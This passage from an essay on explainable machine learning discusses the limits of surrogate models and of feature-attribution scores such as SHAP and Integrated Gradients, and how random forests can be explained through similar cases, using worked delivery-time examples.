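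A surrogate can match a black box's outputs exactly and still be wrong about which inputs it uses. For example, a black box might return the square of one input and ignore which group a case belongs to. Two cases in group A have inputs 0 and 2, and one case in group B has input 1, so the outputs are 0, 4 and 1. A linear surrogate that doubles the input and subtracts 1 for group B reproduces all three outputs. Its group coefficient only corrects for the error of fitting a straight line to a curve. Changing a case's group while keeping its input fixed would reveal the mistake, but this requires access to the black box.

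*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) looks for good explanations among models that predict well. Its proof assumes that a badly unfaithful explanation cannot lead to a nearly optimal model by accident. Correlated inputs can break this assumption, as they do for the courier's surrogate that uses only weight.

Rudin's claim that a perfect surrogate would replace the black box applies to surrogates of the whole function. A local surrogate can match the black box exactly in one region and be useless elsewhere. For example, the two-tree forest is constant for all inputs below 2.5, so a constant surrogate matches it exactly there. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so a linear model matches them exactly in some region around almost every input. But that region may be tiny, and a reader who doesn't know its size can't use the match.

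A mathematical result supports Rudin's argument in the case of surrogates for the whole function. *The Query Channel* (2026) cites a proof by Rao that any surrogate much simpler than the black box, measured by the length of the shortest program that computes it, must have a non-negligible error. The paper adds that methods such as LIME may fail to recover a simple and valid explanation from the black box's responses to randomly altered inputs, even when one exists.

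Fleisher gives the best philosophical reply to the objection that surrogates probably provide little understanding. He reconstructs the objection as an inference from the facts that a surrogate computes a different function from the black box and matches it imperfectly. He grants both facts but rejects the inference. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as if they did not interact, and its predictions are imperfect, but it still helps people understand gases because it is simple and isolates a real pattern. Fleisher argues that LIME's linear models can do the same for a neural network.

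The comparison also shows when the reply fails. Scientists know the conditions under which the gas law works, but a slope reported without a region or an error comes with no such conditions. Sullivan considers a stricter standard, under which a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the result. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that assumed emissions from roads spread only 5 km, while those from farms travelled much farther. The model overstated the contribution of farms and understated that of roads, and its developers later removed the assumption. A line that ignores slight curvature is like the gas law, but one that assigns the effect of age to race has the same fault as the nitrogen model. Sullivan concludes that leading methods for scoring inputs often fail this standard.

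Rudin recommends using an interpretable model from the start. She points out that a model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. She also proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. A slope reported with its region and error fits that description well.

Her argument raises the question of why we shouldn't replace the forest with the forest-guided smoother when it predicts about as well, as Verdinelli and Wasserman found in their examples. The smoother's line and weights would then be part of how each prediction is calculated, rather than an approximation to that calculation. The forest would still supply the bandwidths, so a reader could see which neighbourhood the smoother used but not fully understand why.

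### What feature attributions cannot establish

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the scores that SHAP and similar methods give to inputs reveal what would happen if an input changed. Its theorem covers methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a baseline, such as the training data. Linearity means that when the model is a sum of one-input functions, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages slopes along a path from a baseline to the query.

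With one input, completeness alone determines the score. Suppose an app predicts delivery time from distance alone. If it predicts 20 minutes for one delivery and 16 minutes on average, distance gets a score of 4, whether the predicted time rises, falls or stays flat around that delivery. The theorem extends this to many inputs. For any behaviour near the query and any score, a rich enough class of models contains one with both.

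Someone who uses the scores to decide between two possible behaviours therefore faces

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

where specificity is the guaranteed chance of being right when the first behaviour holds, and sensitivity is the same for the second. A coin flip achieves one half for each, and no test based on the scores can raise one guarantee without lowering the other just as much. The theorem requires the baseline to include inputs outside the region of interest. It also requires a class that includes models with the chosen behaviour near the query and piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which reasonably complex neural networks satisfy.

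Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, because a worst-case theorem does not show that the scores fail for the models people train. They trained ten networks on each dataset and varied single inputs by up to 10 per cent of their range. They checked whether the scores could be used to predict the direction of the model's response and whether it was unusually large. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tests. Every method was close to guessing on images, but that test varied one pixel at a time, and few people would want to know the effect of a single pixel.

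The theorem doesn't cover local slopes, because they need not sum to a particular total. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always gives the right answer for a small enough change in one input, though that may mean a very small change. This is compatible with Günther and colleagues' result that gradients are uninformative, because their result concerns what a gradient reveals about the function at other inputs.

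SHAP was designed to divide up a prediction, not to forecast the effect of changing the inputs, but many users read its scores as forecasts. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

Their constructive answer is to define the question and query the model directly. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input, and the user wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. A test with $n$ random queries never raises a false alarm and detects such a change with probability at least

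$$1 - \Bigl(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n .$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries detect the change 92 per cent of the time. For ten inputs that may change together, the test needs about 20,000 queries. Repeated queries are therefore a practical way to check one slope, but searching for every interaction requires many more of them.

Another option is to score groups of inputs together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for separate inputs can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, but scores for groups can succeed. Two nearly identical inputs would then get one effect for the pair, and a local slope can estimate that combined effect reliably.

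### Explanation by similar cases

A forest's weights avoid much of Rudin's objection because they are part of the calculation that produced the prediction, not a surrogate for it. A list of cases with their exact weights shows which outcomes the forest averaged, but not why those cases counted as similar.

Suppose a courier's app predicts 14 minutes for a delivery, and the five cases with the most weight in the prediction were all short trips with light parcels on Monday mornings. Any of those three features could have made them similar to the new delivery. Cases with little or no weight can help show which features mattered. If short trips with light parcels on Friday afternoons have no weight, the day or the time probably mattered. If short trips with heavy parcels on Monday mornings also have a lot of weight, how heavy the parcel was probably didn't matter. A list of only the most similar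 cases leaves out these comparisons.

When a nearest-neighbour method uses a fixed distance, the reader can see from the rule why cases count as similar. For example, the app might select deliveries within 1 km and 5 kg of the query. A forest learns its rule from the outcomes and stores it in thousands of splits, so the reader would need the bandwidths, or the splits themselves, to see which inputs determined the neighbourhood's boundaries.

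Similar cases can still reveal something about the forest's outputs nearby. Let $p$ be a case's proximity to the query, the share of trees in which they land in the same leaf. Each leaf is a box, so in those trees every input between the query and the case, in the sense of the box that has them at opposite corners, gets the same prediction as the query. The remaining trees can differ by at most the range of the training outcomes. Across that box, the forest's prediction must therefore stay within

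$$(1-p) \times (\text{largest outcome} - \text{smallest outcome})$$

of its value at the query. In the four-case forest, the case at 1 shares a leaf with the query 2.2 in both trees, so the prediction must be 3.5 everywhere between them. The case at 3 shares a leaf in only one tree, so the limit is 5, while the actual difference is 3.

When $p$ is close to one, this limit gives a reader a region and a largest error, which a list of weights does not. It requires the proximities rather than the weights, and it describes only the fitted forest.
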